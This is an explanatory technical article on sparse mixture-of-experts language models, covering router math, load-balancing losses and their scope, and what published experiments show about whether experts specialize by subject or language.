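# Expert specialization in sparse mixture-of-experts models under load balancing

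## How a mixture-of-experts layer works and what specialization can mean

A sparse mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which each input passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small learned component, the router, chooses the experts for each input. Many of the largest language models use this design because it lets developers enlarge a model without a proportional increase in computation per word. The name suggests a division of labour by subject, with one expert for chemistry and another for law. Whether training produces such a division matters in practice because, if only a few experts held some dangerous body of knowledge, a developer could delete them and keep the rest. But developers also train the router to spread the work roughly evenly across experts, which can conflict with a division by subject.

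### From one feed-forward network to many

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of numbers called its hidden state. In a transformer, the standard architecture, the hidden state passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward network then works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a large weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the hidden state. An ordinary transformer, called a dense model, puts every token through the same feed-forward network.

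A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention and replaces the single feed-forward network with N of them, identical in shape but with separate weights. The router is one more matrix, with a row for each expert. Multiplying the hidden state x by that matrix gives N scores, s₁ to s_N. Top-k routing keeps the k highest scores and discards the others, and a function called the softmax turns the survivors into positive weights that sum to one:

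gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Both sums run over only the k selected experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and y is the output of the layer. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced this form with random noise added to the scores. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the same form without mentioning noise. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a variant whose router computes its scores with the square root of a softplus instead of the sigmoid used in the previous generation.

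As an example, a toy layer has four experts, k = 2, and a hidden state of two numbers, x = (1, 2). The router's rows are (0.2, 0.9), (1.5, −0.5), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the scores are 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores, so only they run. A softmax over those two scores gives expert 1 a weight of e²/(e² + e¹) = 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and expert 3 the remaining 0.27. If expert 1 outputs (1, 0) and expert 3 outputs (−1, 2), the layer's output is 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (−1, 2) = (0.46, 0.54). Adding this to x gives the hidden state that goes on to the next layer, (1.46, 2.54). Experts 2 and 4 get no training signal from this token, because the signal reaches an expert only through its output.

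The router learns together with the rest of the model. If a larger weight on expert 1 would have improved the prediction, training raises expert 1's score for similar hidden states. But the selection of experts changes abruptly. A slightly different x could raise expert 2's score above expert 3's, and the output would jump. Shazeer and colleagues wrote that such discontinuities were worrying in theory but had not caused them problems in practice.

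A real model repeats this at every layer, with a separate router and set of experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers of 128 experts, or 4,608 experts in total, and sends each token to four experts per layer. Each token therefore passes through 144 experts, and each layer has about 10.7 million possible sets of four. With so many experts and combinations, the phrase "the chemistry expert" is already doubtful. The term is also easy to confuse with an unrelated use in DeepSeek's report, where "experts" can also mean whole models that its engineers fine-tuned separately on mathematics, coding and other fields before merging their abilities into one model.

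### Two ways of counting parameters

Since only k of the N experts run on each token, the model has two parameter counts. Its total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are the weights used to process one token. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, approximates the active count as all the weights outside the experts, plus k/N of the weights in the routed experts, plus the weights of any experts that run on every token.

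OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model stores 116.8 billion parameters, 114.7 billion of them in its mixture-of-experts layers. Each token uses four of the 128 experts in each layer, or one thirty-second of those parameters, which is about 3.6 billion. Attention adds 0.96 billion, and the final matrix that converts hidden states into word probabilities adds about 0.58 billion. The total is 5.1 billion, which matches the number of active parameters OpenAI reports. Using only a few experts reduces computation but not memory use, because the machine must still hold every expert in memory. About 98% of this model's weights are in the experts, which is why people look there for a model's knowledge, but the other 2% are involved in almost everything the model does.

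### Why developers balance the load

Shazeer and colleagues observed that, without load balancing, the router tends to settle into giving large weights to the same few experts every time. They explained that this imbalance reinforces itself. An expert that happens to score a little higher early in training receives more tokens, so it improves faster, and training then pushes its scores up further. The end result is routing collapse, in which a handful of experts process nearly all the tokens and the others stay close to their random starting point.

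Developers have two reasons to prevent this. The first is wasted capacity. An expert that receives few tokens gets little training, so its weights take up memory but contribute almost nothing. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, a study from Amazon, measure the waste by capping each expert's share of the tokens at 1/N, where N is the number of experts, and adding up the capped shares. The sum is 1 when loads are perfectly even and 1/32 when one of 32 experts receives every token.

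The other reason is speed. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers place different experts on different devices, send each token's hidden state to the devices holding its experts, and collect the outputs. The next step cannot begin until the busiest device has finished. If eight devices hold one expert each and 8,000 tokens are each sent to one expert, even loads give each device 1,000 tokens. If one expert receives 4,000 instead, this step takes about four times as long, and the other seven devices are idle for most of it. The busy device may also run out of memory. Shazeer and colleagues noticed that equal importance does not guarantee even loads, because one expert can receive a few tokens with large weights while another receives many with small weights. They therefore added separate penalties for imbalance in importance and in load.

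Most developers now use a load-balancing loss, which is an extra training penalty on uneven loads, or a substitute for it. Neither aim of balancing concerns what the experts learn. Li points out that an even load helps throughput but does not show that useful specialization has occurred, and Falke and colleagues warn that both aims can work against specialization.

### Origins

Mixtures of experts predate large language models by decades. In *Adaptive mixtures of local experts* (1991), Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several networks together with a gating network that weighted their outputs, so that each network could fit a different region of the inputs. All the experts normally ran on every input, as Li notes, so doubling their number roughly doubled the computation. The method was designed to divide the work among experts, and savings in computation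 came later.

In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues introduced a mixture-of-experts layer that ran only the top few experts. They placed it between recurrent layers, an older design than the transformer, and it had up to 137 billion parameters. In one series of models, they held the computation per word roughly constant, kept four experts active and varied the total number. With 4,096 experts, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 24% lower than in models with the same computation but without extra experts to select from. They wrote that the experts "tend to become highly specialized based on syntax and semantics".

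*Switch Transformers* (Fedus et al., 2021) applied a simpler mixture-of-experts layer to the transformer, sending each token to only one expert. It reported pre-training up to seven times faster than comparable dense models on the same hardware, and described models with up to a trillion parameters. By then, the case for mixture-of-experts rested almost entirely on computational efficiency.

### Which leading models use it

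Developers' own documents confirm that several leading model families use mixture-of-experts layers. DeepSeek describes its models in detail, while OpenAI does so only for its open-weight models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro is a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer and gives the usual reason, that the design separates a model's capacity from its computation per token, but it contains no parameter counts. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's open-weight Gemma 4 family, which has both dense and mixture-of-experts members. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* gives the sizes of the sparse one. Li's survey gives figures for two more Chinese families, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, and Falke and colleagues also classify Qwen3 as a mixture of experts.

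| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3% | Li |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 5% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9% | Li |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 4% | OpenAI |
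| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion | 15% | Raschka |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% | OpenAI |

Among developers of the most capable models, Anthropic does not appear to have published the architecture of its Claude models, nor OpenAI that of its closed GPT models. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a mixture of experts but cites no source for this, so the listing is weak evidence. Google's statement covers Gemini 3 Pro. By October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page had an entry for a successor, Gemini 4 Argon, whose design can't be established from the earlier model's card.

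There is good evidence that expert sparsity is compatible with frontier performance, though it may not be the only sparsity constraint shown to be. Gemini 3 Pro, a sparse mixture-of-experts model, was Google's most advanced model when it appeared in November 2025, and DeepSeek's researchers judged from reasoning benchmarks that their best V4 model trailed the frontier by about three to six months. The loss in quality also looks modest. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page compares a sparse model with a dense model of 31 billion parameters. The sparse model uses about an eighth as many active parameters and scores 82.3% against 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, and 77.1% against 80.0% on a set of competitive coding problems. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the dense model also has more total parameters.

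Expert sparsity is the publicly documented way of restricting which feed-forward weights a token uses in models at or near the frontier, but it is not the only kind of sparsity in these models. DeepSeek-V4 also has sparse attention, in which a token attends to only a selection of the compressed earlier context, and every other attention block in gpt-oss is limited to a window of 128 tokens.

Setting most of a model's individual weights to zero produces a different kind of sparsity from that of a mixture of experts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models with as few as one weight in a thousand left nonzero. The parts of the network responsible for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models, but training and running the sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models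 of similar ability. Gao and colleagues thought it unlikely that the approach would ever reach frontier capability, and a November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes the extra computation as substantial. In Gao and colleagues' terms, a mixture of experts is weight-dense because nearly all its weights are nonzero, so its sparsity does not by itself make the inside of any expert easier to interpret.

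### Three senses of specialization

The sentence from 2017 about syntax and semantics could mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

An expert has a *routing preference* when the router selects it more often for some inputs than for others. Recording the router's selections is enough to establish this. Falke and colleagues tested for it using Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including Thai, Hebrew and Korean. For each expert, they find the language that supplies the largest share of its tokens, then average those shares over all experts. They include only tokens that a classifier could confidently assign to one language, since digits and punctuation appear in all of them. An expert that received only Thai tokens would score 1. They call the average a measure of expert specialization, which is accurate if specialization means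 routing preference.

*Functional specialization* concerns what an expert's output does. For example, one expert's output might raise the probability of a closing bracket whenever a bracket is open. To show this, a researcher has to remove that output, or replace it with its average, and see whether the model now fails to close brackets but does other things as well as before. Gao and colleagues held their small circuits to this standard. Deleting the few units in a circuit severely reduced performance on its task, while freezing all the other units at their average values preserved it.

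*Separability* is the strongest of the three. A group of experts is separable if removing it removes one body of knowledge and leaves the rest intact. For example, a dozen experts would be separable with respect to virology if deleting them left the model unable to answer virology questions but as good as before at cell biology and everything else. A test of separability therefore needs questions on other subjects as well as virology.

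Routing preference is by far the easiest kind of specialization to measure, but it need not imply the other kinds. Suppose a layer has 128 experts, routes each token to four of them, and balances their loads perfectly. Out of a million tokens, each expert must process 31,250. If 2% of the tokens, or 20,000, are about chemistry and one expert receives half of them, it receives chemistry tokens at 16 times the average rate. Yet 21,250 of the tokens it processes, more than two thirds of its load, are about other things, and 10,000 chemistry tokens never reach it. Deleting the expert would disturb more text outside chemistry than inside. Even if it received every chemistry token, the balancing rule would still send it 11,250 others, because the subject is too small to fill an average expert's load.

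When an expert is deleted, the router sends its tokens to the remaining experts with the highest scores. In the toy layer above, removing expert 1 and its row in the router leaves expert 3 with the highest score and expert 2 with the next highest, so the token still passes through two experts, now with softmax weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Whether the model has lost anything depends on what experts 2 and 3 learned and on what the attention and the other layers can supply, and the router's statistics don't measure either.

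In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 replaces the learned selection of experts with a fixed hash of the token's ID, so a given token always goes to the same experts. Those experts have the sharpest possible routing preference, and they had it before training began. Conversely, a shared expert, which processes every token, has no routing preference but may still do a very specific job.

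## The load-balancing loss and the set of tokens it is computed over

Load balancing restricts what an expert can specialize in. How severe the restriction is depends on the balancing scope, which is the set of tokens the training code counts together. An expert can favour chemistry if the experts' shares need to even out only over thousands of documents, but not if every expert must take an equal share of each document. Recent experiments suggest that the balancing scope matters more than the choice of balancing method.

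### The loss and its gradient

For one layer, the most common load-balancing loss is

L = N · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

The sum runs over all N experts. The first factor, fᵢ, is the share of routing selections that go to expert i. If the router selects k experts for each of T tokens, and Cᵢ of those selections are expert i, then fᵢ = Cᵢ / (kT). The second factor, Pᵢ, is the average probability the router assigns to expert i over the same T tokens. These probabilities come from a softmax over the scores of all N experts, including those not selected for the token.

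The fᵢ sum to one, and so do the Pᵢ. Even routing therefore makes every fᵢ and Pᵢ equal to 1/N, so the sum of their products is 1/N. Fedus and Zoph multiply this sum by N so that the even value is 1 however many experts there are. Training multiplies this loss by a small coefficient and adds it to the ordinary prediction loss. Fedus and Zoph tried coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which evened out the load quickly without interfering with the training loss.

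*Skywork-MoE* (2024), a report on training a model of this kind, explains that developers don't penalize uneven counts directly, for example by squaring each expert's deviation from an even share, because counts provide no gradient. Training computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Such a move almost always leaves every token with the same experts, so the counts stay the same and their derivative is zero. At the rare points where a token switches experts, the counts jump and have no derivative.

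The router's probabilities, by contrast, change smoothly. The gradient therefore flows only through Pᵢ, while fᵢ serves as a fixed weight during each training step, as *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also notes. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, work out the gradient for k = 1. If zₜᵢ is the router's score for expert i on token t, and pₜᵢ is the corresponding probability, then

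∂L/∂zₜᵢ = (N/T) · pₜᵢ · (fᵢ − Σⱼ fⱼ pₜⱼ)

The bracket compares expert i's load with an average load weighted by the token's own probabilities. Training lowers the scores of experts whose load is above this average and raises the scores of the others.

### The same routing at two scopes

Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them. It splits code tokens evenly between experts 1 and 2, and prose tokens evenly between experts 3 and 4. For simplicity, let Pᵢ equal fᵢ.

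Within a single sequence of code, f = (½, ½, 0, 0), so the loss is 4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2. A sequence of prose also gives 2. Over an equal mix of code and prose, every fᵢ is ¼, and the loss is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. This is the lowest possible value when P and f are equal, because the loss then equals 1 + N · Σᵢ (fᵢ − 1/N)². Computing the loss over each sequence therefore penalizes the same routing that goes unpenalized when the loss is computed over the mix.

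For example, the router might give a code token probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for experts 1 to 4. If the load-balancing loss uses loads counted within the code sequence, experts 1 and 2 each have a load of 0.5 and experts 3 and 4 have a load of 0. The average load, weighted by the token's probabilities, is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. The loss therefore lowers the token's scores for experts 1 and 2, whose loads are above this average, and raises its scores for experts 3 and 4, which otherwise process prose. If the loss uses loads counted over the mix, every expert has a load of 0.25, which is also the average. The gradient of the load-balancing loss is then zero for this token, and only the prediction loss affects where the token goes.

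The wide scope does not reward specialization, though. A router that sent a quarter of the code and a quarter of the prose to each expert would also have a loss of 1. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves for k = 1 that exact balance and specialized experts can coexist, and explains that balancing constrains how much each expert is used rather than what it learns. This explanation holds for a batch as a whole, but when the loss is computed over one sequence on one subject, limiting how much each expert is used also limits what it can learn.

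### A low loss can hide an uneven load

Top-k routing does not force P and f to be equal, and when they differ the loss can fall below 1. Tao and colleagues give an example with two experts and six tokens. Two tokens go to expert 1, each with a probability of 1. The other four go to expert 2, each with a probability of 0.6 against 0.4 for expert 1. Then f = (⅓, ⅔) and P = (0.6, 0.4), so the loss is 2 × (0.2 + 0.267) = 0.93. This is lower than the loss of 1 for perfect balance, although expert 2 has twice the load of expert 1.

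They call this pattern token gerrymandering, because the router selects one expert for a few tokens by a wide margin and the other for many tokens by a narrow one. With two experts the loss can't fall below 7/8, but with more experts it can fall much further. In a layer of 64 experts where 48 are never selected, it can be as low as about 0.08 with suitable router probabilities. Computing the loss over a larger set of tokens does not fix this, because the same algebra applies to any set.

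Tao and colleagues also found the symptom outside these constructed cases, in a real training run. The model had 48 layers, 47 of them with 64 experts each, and balanced the load within each sequence with a coefficient of 0.05, five times the value that Fedus and Zoph chose. Over several thousand steps, the load-balancing loss summed over those 47 layers fell from 46.9 to 41.3, where perfect balance would give 47. Over the same steps, the load on the busiest expert in the worst layer rose from 2.7 to 6.3 times the average, and the prediction loss rose from 2.47 to 2.52. When they restarted from a checkpoint saved before these changes began and cut the coefficient to 0.005, the busiest expert's load stayed at about 2.5 times the average and the prediction loss fell to 2.36.

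The records from the first run don't include f and P for the same sets of tokens, so they can't confirm that gerrymandering was the cause. They do show that a falling load-balancing loss is not evidence of a more even load. Token counts are a better measure of how balanced a model is.

### How the scope became narrow

A narrow scope was usually a side effect of how developers of large models divide the work. Each training update uses a global batch of hundreds or thousands of sequences, which the training system splits into micro-batches of a few sequences per device. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, points out that most open-source training frameworks computed the load-balancing loss separately on each device and then averaged the results. Developers also tend to fill a micro-batch with text from one domain. In the example above,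 a device with only code and a device with only prose would each have a loss of 2, so the average would also be 2, even though the load over both devices was perfectly even.

Qiu and colleagues fix this by sharing the selection frequencies across devices. Each device sends the others its N values of fᵢ for each layer, which is far less data than a full table of tokens and experts, and all devices use the average. The device with code then combines the shared f = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) with its own P = (½, ½, 0, 0), which gives 4 × (¼ × ½ + ¼ × ½) = 1. Averaging the loss over devices gives exactly the loss for the whole set, because the loss is linear in P once f is fixed.

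When there are too few devices to process the global batch at once, a training system processes it in rounds and updates the weights only after the last. Qiu and colleagues add a buffer that accumulates the selection counts across rounds and resets after each update. Tao and colleagues note that this gives only an approximation, because each round uses only the counts accumulated so far and the system never corrects the earlier gradients. To compute the exact loss, it would have to keep every round's intermediate results in memory or run the router over all the data beforehand. The approximation seems to work well in practice. In one of the Qwen experiments, a scope of 128 sequences with the buffer gave a perplexity of 7.199, compared with 7.198 for a scope of 512 without it.

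A running average over many updates can widen the set of tokens further. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a statistical bias. The aim is to balance the load over all the training data, but the average penalty over small batches is higher than the penalty on the average load, just as the code and prose sequences score 2 separately and 1 together. Training on small batches therefore pushes the router to balance each batch. The paper's method replaces fᵢ with a function of a running average of the router's probabilities. In the simplest version, the function is the running average itself, so the loss keeps its usual form but includes the router's past behaviour.

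### What the Qwen experiments found

Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes. The smallest had 3.4 billion parameters, 0.6 billion of them active, and 64 experts per layer. The other two had 15 billion and 43 billion parameters and 160 experts per layer. All three models had four shared experts and sent each token to four routed experts. Computing the load-balancing loss over a larger set of tokens lowered perplexity at every size.

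| Total parameters | Training tokens | Narrow scope (sequences) | Perplexity | Wide scope (sequences) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 512 | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 | 7.347 | 512 | 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 512 | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 128, with buffer | 5.779 |

In the first row, perplexity fell by 1.6%, and a scope of 32 sequences was enough for most of that drop, bringing it to 8.062. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 41.6% to 43.5%. The gain is modest but takes little extra computation. Widening the scope from two sequences to eight improved the smallest model more than going from four active experts to six, which takes 50% more computation in the experts.

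A wide scope contains more tokens than a narrow one, which makes the estimate of each expert's load less noisy, and its text is more varied. Qiu and colleagues separated these two effects with a control. They pooled the selections from all devices, drew a random sample of tokens no larger than a micro-batch, and computed fᵢ from that sample. This keeps the number of tokens small but gives them the variety of the global batch. Perplexity was 8.041 with this sample, 8.038 with the full global batch and 8.167 with an ordinary micro-batch. In a longer run with a micro-batch of two sequences, the figures were 7.214, 7.198 and 7.383, respectively. Variety alone accounts for about 98% of the global batch's improvement over the micro-batch in the first setting and 91% in the second.

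Reducing the coefficient helped much less than widening the scope, which suggests that an overly strong penalty is not the only reason the narrow scope does harm. At a scope of four sequences, halving the coefficient lowered perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, and cutting it to an eighth gave 8.159. The larger improvement was about a tenth of that from widening the scope.

Widening the scope earlier in training also gave lower perplexity. In the 100,000-step runs, using a scope of 512 from the start gave a final perplexity of 7.199. Switching from a scope of 2 to 512 after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, and switching after 50,000 steps gave 7.322. This fits earlier findings that most routing choices settle early in training, and it suggests that widening the scope later can't fully undo the effects of starting with a narrow one.

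To measure specialization, Qiu and colleagues recorded how often each expert was selected on held-out text from several domains. Under micro-batch balancing, almost all experts were selected equally often on English literature. A few were selected somewhat more often on code and mathematics, but none had a frequency above 0.15. Under global-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. The router also gave higher probabilities to the experts it selected, especially in domains where selection was more concentrated. The load-balancing loss and another penalty on the router's scores both make these probabilities more uniform, and only the prediction loss makes them less uniform, so Qiu and colleagues infer that global-batch balancing brings routing closer to what prediction requires.

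All of this is evidence of routing preference. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis rests mainly on selection frequencies, without more rigorous validation. They did not disable the experts that were often selected for mathematics, so the results don't establish what those experts compute or whether other experts could replace them. The perplexity results show only that the model as a whole benefits from being able to route unevenly within a domain.

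Training is slower with the wide scope. In the 43-billion-parameter model, a training step took 1.64 seconds with the wide scope and 1.55 seconds with the narrow one. Communication accounted for about one percentage point of the 5.8% slowdown, and the rest came mainly from devices waiting for the one with the busiest experts. Adding back a micro-batch loss with 1% of the weight reduced the step to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. Falke and colleagues distinguish between avoiding routing collapse, which requires each expert to get enough tokens over the course of training, and maximizing speed, which requires nearly equal loads in every micro-batch. Developers who treated these as one requirement balanced loads much more strictly than preventing collapse requires.

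At least some later models use the wide scope. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 computes its load-balancing loss over the global batch, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL balance load mainly by adjusting router biases. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes another model trained with the global-batch loss, citing Qiu and colleagues' argument about specialization.

### A test with known domains

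Domains such as "mathematics" and "literature" have vague boundaries, so it is hard to tell how specialized a router could have become. Amazon's routing testbed avoids this problem by using its eight Wikipedia languages, in equal amounts, as the domains. The standard model has 270 million parameters, 50 million active, and a single layer of 32 experts. Each token goes to four experts, so each of the eight languages could have four experts to itself.

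Falke and colleagues compare learned routers with a reference router that imposes this division. They trained a classifier to identify each token's language. The classifier had no attention layers, so it could not label a comma as Thai because of the surrounding words. It was right for 79% of tokens. The reference router sends tokens that the classifier identified confidently and correctly to the four experts for their language, and lets the model route the rest freely. Applying this rule to about half of the tokens gave a lower loss than any learned router they tested, but the loss was higher than with learned routing when the rule covered every token. This supports the premise that dividing tokens by language helps these models, and that learned routers lose some of this benefit when they mix languages.

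They then score each learned router over the global batch with the measures of specialization and wasted capacity described earlier, whose formulas are:

Routing purity = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxd (fᵢ,d / fᵢ)

Expert utilization = Σᵢ min(fᵢ, 1/N)

Here fᵢ,d is the share of all selections that go to expert i and come from language d, and maxd takes the largest of these shares across languages. An expert that received all eight languages equally would have a purity of ⅛. The average weights every expert equally, so an expert that received ten tokens, all in Thai, would raise purity as much as one that received thousands, all in one language. High purity is therefore weak evidence of specialization unless utilization is also high.

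The main experiment covered 98 configurations, combining four balancing methods (the load-balancing loss, router biases and two assignment algorithms) with scopes from one sequence to all 64 in the global batch. It also varied the strength of balancing where the method allowed it. With a scope of one sequence, purity and utilization traded off almost one for one as the strength changed. With wider scopes, the same model could have high values of both. The difference follows from the loss formula. If every token in a Korean sequence goes to the same four experts, and P equals f, the loss within that sequence is 32 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 8. If each of the eight languages has its own four experts, the loss over equal amounts of all eight is 1.

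At a wide enough scope, all four methods did well, and the differences between them were small compared with the effect of scope. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues, who found that biases also worked much better over a global batch than over a micro-batch. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also reports that a load-balancing loss computed over each batch performed about as well as the bias method when both achieved similar balance. Some of the apparent advantage of one balancing method over another may therefore have come from differences in scope.

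A wide scope is useful only if the hardware can tolerate uneven loads within a micro-batch. Some training systems cap the number of tokens an expert may process at once and drop the excess. Fedus and Zoph describe how a dropped token skips the expert and continues unchanged to the next layer. For one Korean sequence of 8,192 tokens, an even load would be 8,192 × 4 / 32 = 1,024 tokens per expert, but if the experts were perfectly divided by language, four of them would each receive all 8,192. A cap of twice the even load, applied to this sequence, would make each of those four drop three quarters of its tokens. When Falke and colleagues imposed caps, purity fell, and strong balancing at a narrow scope gave the lowest prediction loss, which the specialized configurations had achieved without caps.

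To check the result at a larger scale, Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of Dolma3, a public training mix, with scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences. Utilization was about 0.96 in every case, but a wider scope gave a lower prediction loss, especially on scientific papers and mathematics. This check does not measure specialization because Dolma3 has no known domains to compare with. The researchers infer that better specialization explains the lower loss. The uneven benefit across types of text makes that plausible, but they did not test it directly.

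### Can languages stand in for subjects?

The testbed results are good evidence that scope controls how far a router can separate easily separable domains. The pattern also holds when the setup changes, such as with seven languages instead of eight or 40 experts instead of 32. Its relevance to subjects such as virology is less certain.

Almost every word shows which script it is written in. The classifier identified most tokens without any context, and purity includes only the tokens it classified with high confidence. An expert could therefore reach a purity of 1 by responding to Hebrew letters, regardless of what the passage is about. Subjects are rarely so easy to identify from individual words. An article on virology shares most of its words with an article on cell biology, so a router has to use context to separate them. However, in an eight-layer model, purity was low in the first mixture-of-experts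 layer and highest in the last. If routers used only the script of each token, purity should already have been high in the first layer.

Falke and colleagues also chose equal shares of text so that balancing over the global batch would not conflict with specialization, but real subjects vary enormously in size. One that makes up 2% of the text can't fill an average expert under balanced loads, as the chemistry example showed. The measure may not carry over to ordinary data either. On the testbed, a combined score for purity and utilization had a rank correlation of −0.80 with prediction loss, so better scores went with lower loss. When Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma3, the correlation was only −0.28. They attribute the weaker correlation to prediction loss being noisy in small models, but separating languages could also be a poor guide to what helps on a normal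 mix.

Languages are an even weaker substitute for testing separability. Wikipedia covers chemistry in both Thai and German, so dividing experts by language would leave the same facts in several experts. Deleting the Thai experts might damage the model's Thai, but it would not test whether a developer can remove the model's knowledge of chemistry.

The Qwen experiments come closer to testing real subjects, and they suggest that language affects routing more than subject does. Chinese law, Chinese literature and Chinese instructions shared many of their most popular experts, but few of these were also popular for code. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) use global balancing in *EMO* because their method keeps each document within a limited pool of experts, which micro-batch balancing would oppose. They also trained a standard model for comparison, apparently with global balancing too. When they clustered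 tokens by their routing in that model, the clusters corresponded to categories such as prepositions and proper names. Removing the penalty on division by subject was evidently not enough to make the experts divide that way.

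## Balancing by router biases or fixed assignment

The load-balancing loss evens out loads by changing what the router learns. Developers can instead correct the router's selections directly, or assign tokens to experts by a fixed, unlearned rule. Comparing these methods helps show how much balancing shapes specialization, and whether mixture-of-experts models need learned specialization to work well.

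### Loss-free balancing, step by step

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed giving each expert i a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero. The router selects the k experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the ordinary score, but it weights their outputs using sᵢ alone. After each batch, the training code counts the tokens cᵢ that each expert received and updates the biases:

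bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(c̄ − cᵢ)

Here c̄ is the average count and u is a fixed step size. The bias falls by u for an overloaded expert and rises by u for an underloaded one.

Suppose a layer has three experts and sends each token to one of them. Every batch contains the same six tokens, their scores stay fixed, and u is 0.1.

| Token | Score, expert 1 | Score, expert 2 | Score, expert 3 | Expert in batch 1 | Expert in batch 2 | Expert in batch 3 |
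|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first batch the loads are 4, 2 and 0, and the average is 2. The first update lowers expert 1's bias to −0.1, leaves expert 2's at 0 and raises expert 3's to 0.1. Token D's biased scores for experts 1 and 3 are now 0.50 and 0.55, so D moves to expert 3 and the loads become 3, 2 and 1. The second update changes the biases to −0.2, 0 and 0.2. Token C's biased scores for experts 1 and 3 are now 0.50 and 0.55, so C moves to expert 3 too. All three loads are then 2, and the biases stop changing.

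D's biased score for expert 3 is now 0.65, but the layer still multiplies that expert's output by the original score of 0.45. The bias therefore affects which experts process a token, but not how much weight a chosen expert's output gets.

Wang and colleagues chose a step size of 0.001, at which the same shift would take about 175 updates. A step of 0.0001 left loads uneven early in training, and 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later. Making each step proportional to the imbalance improved the balance slightly but not the perplexity.

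### What removing the gradient frees

The load-balancing loss sends a gradient into the router's weights and the earlier layers that produce the hidden state. This gradient can lower D's score for expert 1 even if expert 1 is the best one for D. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) presents loss-free balancing as a way to avoid this kind of interference. With biases alone, only the prediction loss trains the router. A bias shifts every token's score for an overloaded expert by the same amount, so the tokens that leave are those whose scores favored that expert by the smallest margins. In the example, A and B stay with expert 1 because their scores favor it by wider margins than C's and D's do.

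The load on each expert is still limited, so token C goes to expert 3 even though its score for expert 1 is twice as high. Expert 3 then trains on C and may become good at processing it, and the prediction loss can then raise C's score for expert 3. Balancing therefore still influences what experts learn by changing which tokens they receive.

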